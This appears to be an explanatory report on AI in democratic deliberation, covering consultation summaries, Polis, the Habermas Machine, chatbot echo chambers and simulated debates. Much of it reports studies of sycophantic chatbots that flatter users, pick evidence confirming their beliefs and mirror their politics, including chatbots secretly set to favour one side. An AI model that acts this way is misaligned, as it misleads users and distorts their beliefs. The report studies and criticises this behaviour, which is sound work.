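*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on minority views. It tested summaries by 18 LLMs. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most people's. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

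On tariffs, people who believed they were in a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the others, compared with about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. When the researchers divided people at random into groups of unequal size, the scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The 0.08 gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.07.

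The researchers also used software to pick out unusual arguments, such as the idea that tariffs restart conversations about race. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than other opinions on average. People who felt they were in a minority seldom made such arguments. They often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. A summary can therefore underrepresent someone because their argument is rare or because they sound unsure of it.

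The size of these gaps is uncertain because the scores came from a model trained on people's ratings, and they had a correlation of only about 0.48 with real people's scores. For the best general-purpose LLM, the correlation was about 0.20. Giving the models more opinions did not solve the problem, since the quality of summaries stopped improving after about 100 opinions.

Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes that AI summaries should preserve disagreement, link back to the original comments and let people challenge how a summary represents them. Links are the easiest of these to provide, and they would let a councillor check a surprising claim in seconds. They do not help when the summary leaves a comment out, so residents also need to be able to look up their own comments and see which themes the tool assigned to them.

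*Consult*, a transparency record from Britain's technology department (DSIT), describes the output of the AI tool of the same name as an initial analysis that analysts must take further. At the Water Commission, policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. Ordinary respondents who filled in the questionnaire had less assurance that anyone would read their answers as closely. The government can still change the process, because Consult was in limited testing in September 2026. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 2027 as the date for a wider roll-out.

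### Polis and the Bowling Green experiment

Another approach is to let participants judge one another's comments. On Polis, an open-source website, people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to statements, which prevents arguments between users.

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between people's votes and uses them to place everyone on a map. A clustering algorithm then groups people who are close together. Because the grouping uses only votes, a person's dialect or writing style cannot affect which group they are placed in.

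To find statements that every group accepts, Polis estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. One group might have 900 members and another 100.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the library for six months to save money | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |
| Keep the accessible toilet open during the work | 70% | 90% | 72% | 0.63 |

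A simple count puts the closure first, while the product favours the toilet. Bridging-based ranking applies a similar principle to social media feeds.

This protects a minority only if its members vote alike and there are enough of them to form a group. Fifteen wheelchair users among 15,000 residents would probably be scattered across larger groups. Their statement would still appear on the site, but other residents would decide its score.

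In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents how the area should develop. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied Sensemaker, which uses an LLM to sort statements into topics and summarise where people agree and disagree, with links to the statements. Jigsaw reported that about 7,900 people took part, submitting nearly 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes.

This was an impressive turnout for a local consultation. But the average participant voted on about 130 ideas, roughly 3% of the total, so each idea's score depended on a small share of participants. The turnout also does not show whether Sensemaker's summary kept the rare ideas. To test that, people would have to read the statements independently and compare their findings with the summary, as the Department for Transport did with its themes.

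### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find agreement on statements that someone has already written. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that writes new statements, called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether childcare should be free. An LLM uses these opinions to draft several candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members write criticisms of the chosen statement, and the LLM uses them to draft revisions. The system chooses one of these in the same way, and the members judge the result.

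The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. Another trial with a demographically representative group produced similar results.

The revised statements included criticisms from the minority. But as Sharoff notes, people's positions were more likely to shift towards the majority view. This may have been because the majority had better arguments, or because a polished text in the group's name put pressure on those who disagreed, and the experiment does not show which.

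Critics object that agreeing on a text is not deliberation, because the participants never spoke to one another. Deliberation usually means giving reasons, answering objections and learning why others disagree. A group can also agree on a statement because it is vague. The OECD warns that AI-drafted consensus statements may propose "central options" that hide the complexity of a debate. For example, a council that read only "residents want the roof repaired with minimal disruption" would not learn what residents said about the toilet.

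The system's defenders can reply that participants did read and criticise a text built from other people's views, which is more than most consultations offer. The system could also serve far more people than a citizens' assembly, where a few dozen meet for several weekends. Its defenders would still have to persuade people to use it. In a survey of 1,850 Germans that Sharoff describes, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The survey did not show them AI-written statements, and some might change their minds after seeing good ones.

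### Generative social choice

A single statement may not be able to represent people who disagree. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a short list of statements that includes one for every large enough group. With n people and k statements, a group is large enough if it has at least n/k members.

Suppose a summary of 12 residents' views has room for three statements, so a group needs four members to be entitled to one. Eight residents want more buses and four want accessible toilets. If the summary lists the three most popular statements, all three could be versions of the demand for buses, leaving out the request for accessible toilets.

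Under the new method, an LLM looks for the statement whose fourth-highest rating among the residents is as high as possible. The four residents who like it most become its supporters and leave the pool. The LLM then repeats the search with the remaining eight residents, and again with the last four. This produces two statements about buses and one about toilets.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If four or more residents each rate their own assigned statement below 4 out of 5, there is no other statement that all of them would rate at least 4. The same holds for any other rating.

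The guarantee assumes that the LLM correctly predicts how each person would rate any statement, and that it can find the best statement. Suppose it wrongly predicts that one of the four toilet supporters would love the first statement about buses. She then leaves the pool along with three bus supporters. After the second round, the pool contains the other three toilet supporters and one bus supporter. The last statement has to please all four, so it may be a vague call for "better access to the town centre". A single wrong prediction can leave a small group without a statement of its own, as it could under the method of equal shares.

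In a trial with 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a list of five statements. This suggests that an LLM's predictions can be good enough in practice, at least for groups as large as a fifth of the participants. Much smaller groups are not protected in this way. The fifteen residents who mentioned the toilet would be entitled to a statement only on a list of 1,000, so a council would still need to search separately for rare points and have someone read the results.

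## Whether agreeable chatbots create echo chambers

Chatbots tend to favour their users' opinions, but this doesn't always push people further apart. In an experiment with 30 kinds of decision, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to an ordinary chatbot, even though it mostly gave them arguments for their own side. Chatbots instructed to agree with people did make political opinions slightly more extreme.

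An echo chamber can form in two ways. A user may ask a one-sided question, so that even an accurate answer covers only one side, or the chatbot may adapt its answer to match the user's opinion. Suppose a resident suspects that a new cycle path has hurt local shops. If she asks how cycle paths damage shops, even a neutral chatbot will list the ways they do. If she asks whether the path has affected trade and adds that she thinks it has been a disaster, a sycophantic chatbot will favour evidence of a disaster. Training chatbots not to flatter people would help only with the second question.

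### One-sided questions

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care or student debt, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same 47 articles per topic, with similar numbers for and against.

On average, the share of a person's queries that fitted their existing opinion exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and about 15 with the chatbot. Adding links to sources made no difference. People wrote longer and more expressive queries to the chatbot, and the wording showed their opinions.

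The one-sided questions had mixed effects. Opinions barely changed among either chatbot or search engine users, and the two groups wrote equally one-sided essays. But when both groups then read two new articles, one from each side, the chatbot users favored the article that matched their views more strongly than the search engine users did. Their agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the other group.

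In a second experiment with 223 people, including the chatbot users from the first, some of the chatbots secretly favoured one side. The difference between confirming and opposing queries was 43 points when the chatbot shared the user's opinion and 16 when it was neutral. The two routes can therefore reinforce each other, because an agreeing chatbot encourages more one-sided questions. Users' opinions also moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, though this result was borderline. Users did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

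GPT-4 is now an old model, but the first experiment was mostly about how people phrase questions, which may have changed less than the models have.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

Training on human ratings can amplify a small preference for agreement. Suppose that in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equally good answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user. Developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. The second model learns to score agreement slightly higher, so the chatbot can raise its score each time by agreeing. Unless something else in the training penalises agreement, the chatbot may end up agreeing far more than 55% of the time.

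Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest other possible causes of sycophancy. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it. Models also learn to produce plausible continuations of text, and an answer that fits what the user has written may be more plausible. Better ratings alone might therefore not remove sycophancy.

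Stored details about a user can make a chatbot more agreeable. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Context from their conversations made four of the five models tested more agreeable, and the largest increase came from keeping a short profile of the user in memory. Models also mirrored a user's political views more when they could infer those views accurately.

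A chatbot can also pick up a user's politics within a single conversation. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to play five kinds of political user, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Depending on the user, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

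The simulated users had instructions to keep arguing until the chatbot agreed or they concluded that it never would. Few real voters are this persistent, so the figures probably overstate how often a chatbot changes its position in an ordinary conversation.

### How agreement affects political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on how talking to agreeable chatbots affects people, with 3,285 participants and four political topics. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that in the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o or, in a control group, talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

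The type of chatbot made a clear difference. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, gives these results for GPT-4o:

| Chatbot | Instructions | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | No significant increase in extremity |
| Sycophantic | Affirm the user's view | 2.7 points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain |
| Disagreeable | Question the user's view | 2.3 points less extreme |

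The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, while others only affirmed or challenged it. One-sided facts made opinions more extreme. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but had little effect on extremity. Removing a chatbot's validation but leaving its one-sided facts would therefore make it less pleasant to use and do little to stop users' opinions from becoming more extreme.

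People were poor judges of bias. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred the sycophantic ones when they had a choice.

The shifts were small and followed brief conversations. Repeated conversations might produce larger shifts, or the effect might level off or fade. The result for the standard chatbot is the most relevant to ordinary use, and it gives little support to the idea that one conversation makes people more extreme.

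### Thirty decisions with a chatbot's advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a much wider range of choices. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each worked through 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings and estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some talked to a standard version, and others to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

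The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported that leaning. It agreed with users more than it disagreed in each of the 30 tasks.

To see what this did to decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as giving more money, with people who leaned towards a lower one. They measured choices in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices vary in each task. The chatbot lowered the average choice of the first group by 0.113 and raised that of the second by 0.103:

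Change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without a chatbot, the gap between the groups was 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversations narrowed it by about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many individual results were too uncertain to count as evidence on their own. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of a wider gap.

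Most experts had expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. Conlon and Schwardmann drew attention to sycophancy before asking for a prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

However, extra sycophancy cancelled this benefit. In the version with the extra instruction, the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

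The standard version was also fairly typical of what people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the standard version. There was no significant trend in sycophancy after 2024.

Only a few of the tasks resembled politics. In one, people said how strongly they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. In another, they decided whether to pay 30 cents to vote for a policy that would earn them $2, alongside two computerised voters that chose at random. In a third, they said how much of a competition winner's prize should go to the loser, a question about fairness and redistribution.

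None of these tasks involved a party, a candidate or a group that people might feel loyal to. Someone who has just decided she leans towards giving away a dollar has little reason to defend that position, but someone who has opposed abortion for 20 years may have built friendships around that view. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on topics tied to identity. Personal quarrels may be one such topic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up than those who used a less agreeable one. That comparison doesn't show whether using the sycophantic chatbot was worse than using no chatbot.

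Moving closer together is not always an improvement. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the movement came from learning. On questions of taste or values, people might also converge because they all received similar advice. If the chatbot had a political slant, its users could become less divided but more biased.

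### Whether users see through the flattery

These results depend partly on how people interpret an agreeable answer. A user who expects flattery might discount it, while one who does not realize that the chatbot tailors its replies to suit her might treat each reply as independent evidence.

The difference can be large even when everything the chatbot tells the resident is true. Suppose the cycle path has not hurt trade, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it has. Each shop's report has a 3/5 chance of showing lower sales if the path hurts trade, and a 2/5 chance if it doesn't. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities in its simulations.

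Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that the path hurts trade by the ratio of these chances, (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, each time she sees a bad report, and divide them by 1.5 each time she sees a good one. A neutral chatbot passes on reports at random, so after 25 of them she will typically have seen 10 bad and 15 good. Her odds are then 1.5¹⁰⁻¹⁵ = 0.13, or a probability of about 12%.

Now suppose she keeps voicing her suspicion to a sycophantic chatbot. Each time, it looks at two reports and passes on a bad one if there is one. Both reports are good only 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so out of 25 reports she will typically see 16 bad ones and 9 good ones. If she thinks the chatbot chose them at random, the odds she gives her suspicion rise to 1.5¹⁶⁻⁹ ≈ 17 to 1, a probability of 94%.

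If she knows how the chatbot chooses, she should treat a bad report as much weaker evidence that the path hurts trade. Her chance of receiving one is 84% if the path hurts trade and 64% if it doesn't, so a bad report multiplies her odds by only 0.84/0.64 = 1.31. A good report means that neither of the two was bad, which is strong evidence against her suspicion and multiplies her odds by 0.16/0.36 = 0.44. After the same 25 reports, her odds are now about 0.05.

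| Chatbot | What the user assumes | Bad reports | Good reports | Her belief that the path hurts trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Random selection | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| Sycophantic | Random selection | 16 | 9 | 94% |
| Sycophantic | Selection in her favour | 16 | 9 | 5% |

The user who accounts for flattery does slightly better than she would with the neutral chatbot, because each reply gives her information about two reports. That advantage depends on the chatbot having few reports to choose from. With ten, it could almost always find a bad one, and she would learn almost nothing from its replies.

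Conlon and Schwardmann think many of their participants discounted flattery in this way. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their original leaning than those who used it less, perhaps because they knew what to expect. This explanation also fits the weaker result for the extra-sycophantic version, which flattered people more than they were used to. The evidence is indirect, though, since frequent users may also differ from other people in other ways.

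In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, people behaved more like the user who takes selected evidence at face value. The experiment asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which was that all three were even. Most people think of something narrower, such as numbers rising by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and their confidence in it, and a chatbot gave them new examples.

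Among participants who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Confidence rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale in the chatbot group but fell by 57 points in the random group, whose examples often contradicted their first guess. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one told to choose examples that confirmed their guess.

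Batista and Griffiths also proved a more general result about users who treat such examples as independent evidence. If users' guesses match the strength of their initial beliefs, and the chatbot generates examples to fit each guess, the average belief across all users does not change. Each user can still become more certain of whatever she guessed, so the group gains confidence without getting closer to the truth.

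The two experiments probably reached different results because their chatbots could give different kinds of help. In the number puzzle, the chatbot supplied examples, and a confirming example didn't show solvers that their guessed rule was too narrow. In the decision tasks, even a flattering chatbot raised some objections and useful facts. Most political conversations are more like the decision tasks, but people who ask only for examples that support a suspicion may, like the puzzle solvers, see nothing that would reveal a mistake.

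Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations between users and a chatbot at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk but did not remove it. Warning users that it might be sycophantic also helped only partly, because they still had to work out from its replies how sycophantic it was.

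*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Users who expect politically flattering advice can filter out its predictable slant, but they learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. The distortion matters most when people's political preferences conflict with what they believe. For example, someone who supports a mayor but suspects that the mayor's housing policy has failed could lose more from flattering advice than a supporter who thinks it worked.

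### Chatbots that speak for the other party

Chatbots can also introduce people to views they normally avoid. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In one, people chose between a three-minute conversation with someone from the other party and time spent thinking about their own death. They found the conversation about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes when the partner was a chatbot speaking for the other party.

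A ten-minute conversation with such a chatbot about the environment raised people's warmth towards the other party by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale and corrected some of their mistaken beliefs about the other side's views. In a separate experiment, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 on average, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game.

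The chatbots exaggerated the differences between real partisans. The Republican chatbot's answers showed less concern for buying green products than those of actual Republicans, and the Democratic chatbot's showed more than those of actual Democrats. The chatbots still helped because many people started with an even more exaggerated picture of the other side. But a voter who already understood the other side could learn a stereotype from the same conversation.

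The conversations also had a modest effect on behaviour. After discussing immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% of people chose to talk to a real opponent instead of thinking about death, compared with 61% of the control group. In the final study, however, most of the increase in warmth had disappeared within a week.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Americans to choose an issue and discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, the closest of the four conditions to an echo chamber.

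Compared with that group, affective polarization was 5.3 points (about 11%) lower among people who met an agreeing opponent, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. It was 3.1 points lower among those who met a disagreeing ally, but mainly because they felt colder towards their own party. The second result counts as a reduction in polarization, but is less obviously good for democracy. Neither conversation changed people's positions on the issue.

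Participants found these unexpected conversations less satisfying, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later. A single chat is therefore unlikely to do much to reduce hostility between parties. Regular conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but only if people wanted to have them.

### Reducing sycophancy

A chatbot can give its users a wider view without arguing with them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their original leaning when a larger share of the arguments opposed it. Supporting and opposing arguments seemed to influence people about equally, and there was no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept. Standard chatbots would probably bring people closer together than they do now if their arguments were more even-handed.

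Chatbots that openly take the other side have drawbacks. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots moderated people's opinions, but people also saw them as biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Sharma and colleagues also tested a chatbot that opposed the user's view, which made essays somewhat more balanced but hardly affected the questions people asked.

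Opposing arguments could also help when a question is one-sided. If someone asks how cycle paths damage shops, a chatbot could answer and then mention evidence that the paths bring in customers. But it should follow the evidence, not give both sides of every subject the same number of arguments. Giving false claims about vaccines as much space as the medical evidence would also mislead people.

Less personalisation might weaken the second route, in which the chatbot adapts to the user. In Fortune (2025), Cen, who has studied chatbots' answers about elections, suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop from there. The Penn State researchers suggest giving users more control over how models use their personal details. Clearing a chatbot's memory would not be enough, because *AI Pandering* found that a chatbot can adapt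 to a user's politics within one conversation.

Voting advice is a harder case because the chatbot needs the user's opinions to match her with a party. It could still ignore them when she asks a factual question, such as whether crime has risen. None of these studies tested whether such limits would change people's opinions.

Developers have reasons both to reduce sycophancy and to keep it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, so companies may gain little by adding more flattery. But Rathje and colleagues found that people strongly favoured agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones, so a company that relied on user ratings might stop reducing sycophancy well before its chatbot became neutral.

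Training against sycophancy needs a measure that doesn't depend on how much people like the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann compared models' replies to pairs of messages that described the same decision but leaned in opposite directions. A developer could use similar pairs in training and reward the model for giving both users the same facts and main arguments. To test whether this works, researchers would need to compare the retrained model with the original and with no chatbot, on issues people already care about, then ask the same people again some weeks later.

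## Whether simulated political debates can be trusted

Simulated debates can help a government find concerns it has overlooked, but they have been poor at predicting how people's opinions change. One test was based on a real citizens' panel that had supported two nuclear reactors. With all six models, the simulated debates ended with a majority against the reactors. Results also depend on who hears whom, which model the researchers use, and how they word the prompts.

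### How researchers build a debate

A simulated electorate answers questions one persona at a time. In a simulated debate, the personas, usually called agents, also read one another's messages. Suppose a city wants to know how residents would react to closing the main street to cars. A researcher writes a persona prompt for each agent and sets up a network that determines which agents read each other's messages. In each round, the software gives the LLM an agent's persona, a record of earlier rounds (its memory) and the latest messages from its neighbours in the network. The LLM then writes a reply and states an opinion, for example from −2 (strongly against the closure) to +2 (strongly in favour).

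Simulated debates differ widely in what each agent reads and how opinions are measured. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), each agent debates a randomly chosen neighbour, after which its opinion moves closer to the neighbour's, moves further away or stays the same. Other researchers let all agents read everything, or have a recommender system choose what each one sees. To measure opinions, some researchers ask the agents privately, while others have a second LLM rate the agents' messages.

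### A classical rule for changing opinions

Researchers simulated opinion change with formulas long before LLMs. In a rule that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990, a person's new opinion is a mixture of her original opinion and her neighbours' current ones:

Oᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ × Oᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σ wᵢⱼ × Oⱼ(k)

Oᵢ(k) is person i's opinion after k rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention she gives to neighbour j. λᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how firmly she holds her original opinion.

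Suppose Ana starts at −1, Ben at 0 and Cal at +2, and each weights the other two equally. Cal never changes his mind (λ = 1), while Ana and Ben give half the weight to their original opinions (λ = 0.5). In the first round, Ana moves to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (0 + 2)/2 = 0, and Ben to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.25. In the second round, Ana moves to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (0.25 + 2)/2 ≈ 0.06, and Ben to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 2)/2 = 0.5.

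| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Cal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cal's persistence moves Ana from opposing the closure to slightly favouring it, but her original opinion keeps her view far from his. Every new opinion is an average, so nobody can end up outside the range of starting opinions.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that LLM agents from some model families stayed within the range of their initial opinions, while others moved outside it, as if something besides those opinions were influencing them. In a political simulation, that influence could be the model's own slant.

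### Echo chambers, consensus or neither

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds an earlier simulation in which agents mostly heard views similar to their own. An echo chamber formed again, with agents becoming more polarized overall but more like their neighbours. Polarization rose by 0.590, almost the same as the 0.584 in the original study.

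The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time. Polarization fell sharply when agents saw opposing or random views, but neighbours' opinions did not consistently become less alike. In a version that resembled Twitter, a simpler memory cut the correlation between neighbours' opinions from 0.41 to 0.19. With the original memory but a small Qwen model instead of GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.11). The echo chamber therefore depended on the exposure rule, the memory and the model.

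Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, had every agent choose as neighbours, after each round, the five agents whose current opinions were closest to its own original opinion. Echo chambers formed regardless of the starting network. But the LLM agents ended up less polarized than agents following a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, largely because the LLM agents abandoned their original positions.

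Other simulations drift towards consensus. In 362 debates between agents running on a small Llama model, *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that most ended with similar positions, although nobody had told the agents to agree. *DEBATE* (2025) found that people converge less than agents do, with disagreement in private opinions falling by 0.11 in human groups and by 0.33 in groups of Llama agents. Prompts can prevent this consensus. *Hidden Anchors* describes an earlier study in which networks of agents split into camps only when the researchers prompted them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An echo chamber produced this way is weak evidence that one would form without the instruction.

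*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) found that in formal debates, two Republican agents or two Democratic agents debating alone rarely became more extreme. In the Republican pairs, one agent typically ignored its persona and argued against the other. When the partisans had to win over a neutral agent, Republicans hardened their views on illegal immigration, and Democrats on gun violence and abortion. Having someone to persuade may have kept the agents in their roles. In debates between the two parties, Republican agents drifted towards the Democrats' positions, which the paper attributes to bias in the models.

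### Whether agents respond to one another

An AI agent in a simulated debate may change its opinion without having been persuaded by the other agents. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put agents with Korean personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a policy question. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides. The transcripts looked like good deliberation, with agents answering one another and giving reasons for both sides.

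The researchers then repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own messages. In five of the six models tested, the groups' average final positions were nearly the same as before. On six of seven questions, whether a group started evenly split or unanimous also made little difference. A one-line reminder of their starting position sharply reduced the number of agents that changed sides. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore came from the model continuing its own text.

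Jang and colleagues also gave agents the same counter-argument but changed its stated source. When it was presented as the agent's own previous message, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. Fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

### How a biased minority moves the rest

Other agents' messages can have more influence when some of those agents never change their position. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran ten-round discussions among 50 agents that all read one another's opinions and reasons. The neutral agents started at −1, 0 or 1 on a scale from −2 to +2, while up to ten biased agents stayed at +2 throughout. The table shows how far the neutral agents moved towards +2 on average.

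| Position of the biased agents | No biased agents | 2 biased agents | 10 biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger regulation of AI | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Aggressive action on climate change | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |
| Same set-up with Friedkin and Johnsen's rule | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Ten biased agents had a large effect on every topic. But on vaccines, immigration and climate change, more than a third of the neutral agents' movement also happened without biased agents, so that share probably came from the model. Two biased agents had a much smaller effect, and on climate change the neutral agents moved less than they did with none.

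Berjawi and colleagues suggest that exchanging arguments in words makes agents easier to sway than the classical rule predicts, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the two methods also treated original opinions differently. Under the rule, neutral agents gave half the weight to their original opinions, while the LLM's prompt showed only each agent's previous opinion. If neutral agents instead adopted the average opinion of the other 49 agents, and ten of the 50 agents were biased, the gap between the neutral average and +2 would shrink to 39/49 of its size each round. A gap of 2 points would shrink to 2 × (39/49)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2 after ten rounds, so the neutral average would move 1.8 points. A formula without language can therefore produce shifts about as large as the LLM's.

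The neutral agents also began to write like the biased ones, even when their opinions had moved only moderately. An official who read only the messages would overestimate how much the agents agreed. The study used one small Llama model and biased agents on only one side, so the size of these effects may differ in other simulations.

### Auditing a simulated echo chamber

A robustness audit checks whether a result still holds after reasonable changes to the simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 social media users discussing AI regulation and ran each version 30 times. They fixed the agents' opinions, so the audit could test who interacted with whom but not whether anyone became more extreme. The main measure was the share of replies and reposts between agents on the same side.

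| What changed | Share of interactions within the same side |
|---|---|
| Connected agents' views slightly more alike at the start | Rose from 46.2% to 54.2% |
| Best-connected positions given to supporters of regulation instead of opponents | 75.9% instead of 69.0% |
| Feed lengthened from 5 posts to 10 | Rose from 54.2% to 56.8% |
| Memory lengthened from 2 rounds to 4 | No significant change |
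| Chance of being active in a round raised from 30% to 50% | No significant change |

A small change to the network turned mostly cross-side contact into mostly same-side contact. A city that guessed wrongly about who talks to whom could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether its residents are in echo chambers. Memory had no clear effect, unlike in Sarangi and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because these agents could not change their opinions. Ye and colleagues caution that finding no effect in the range they tested does not prove that a simulation is robust.

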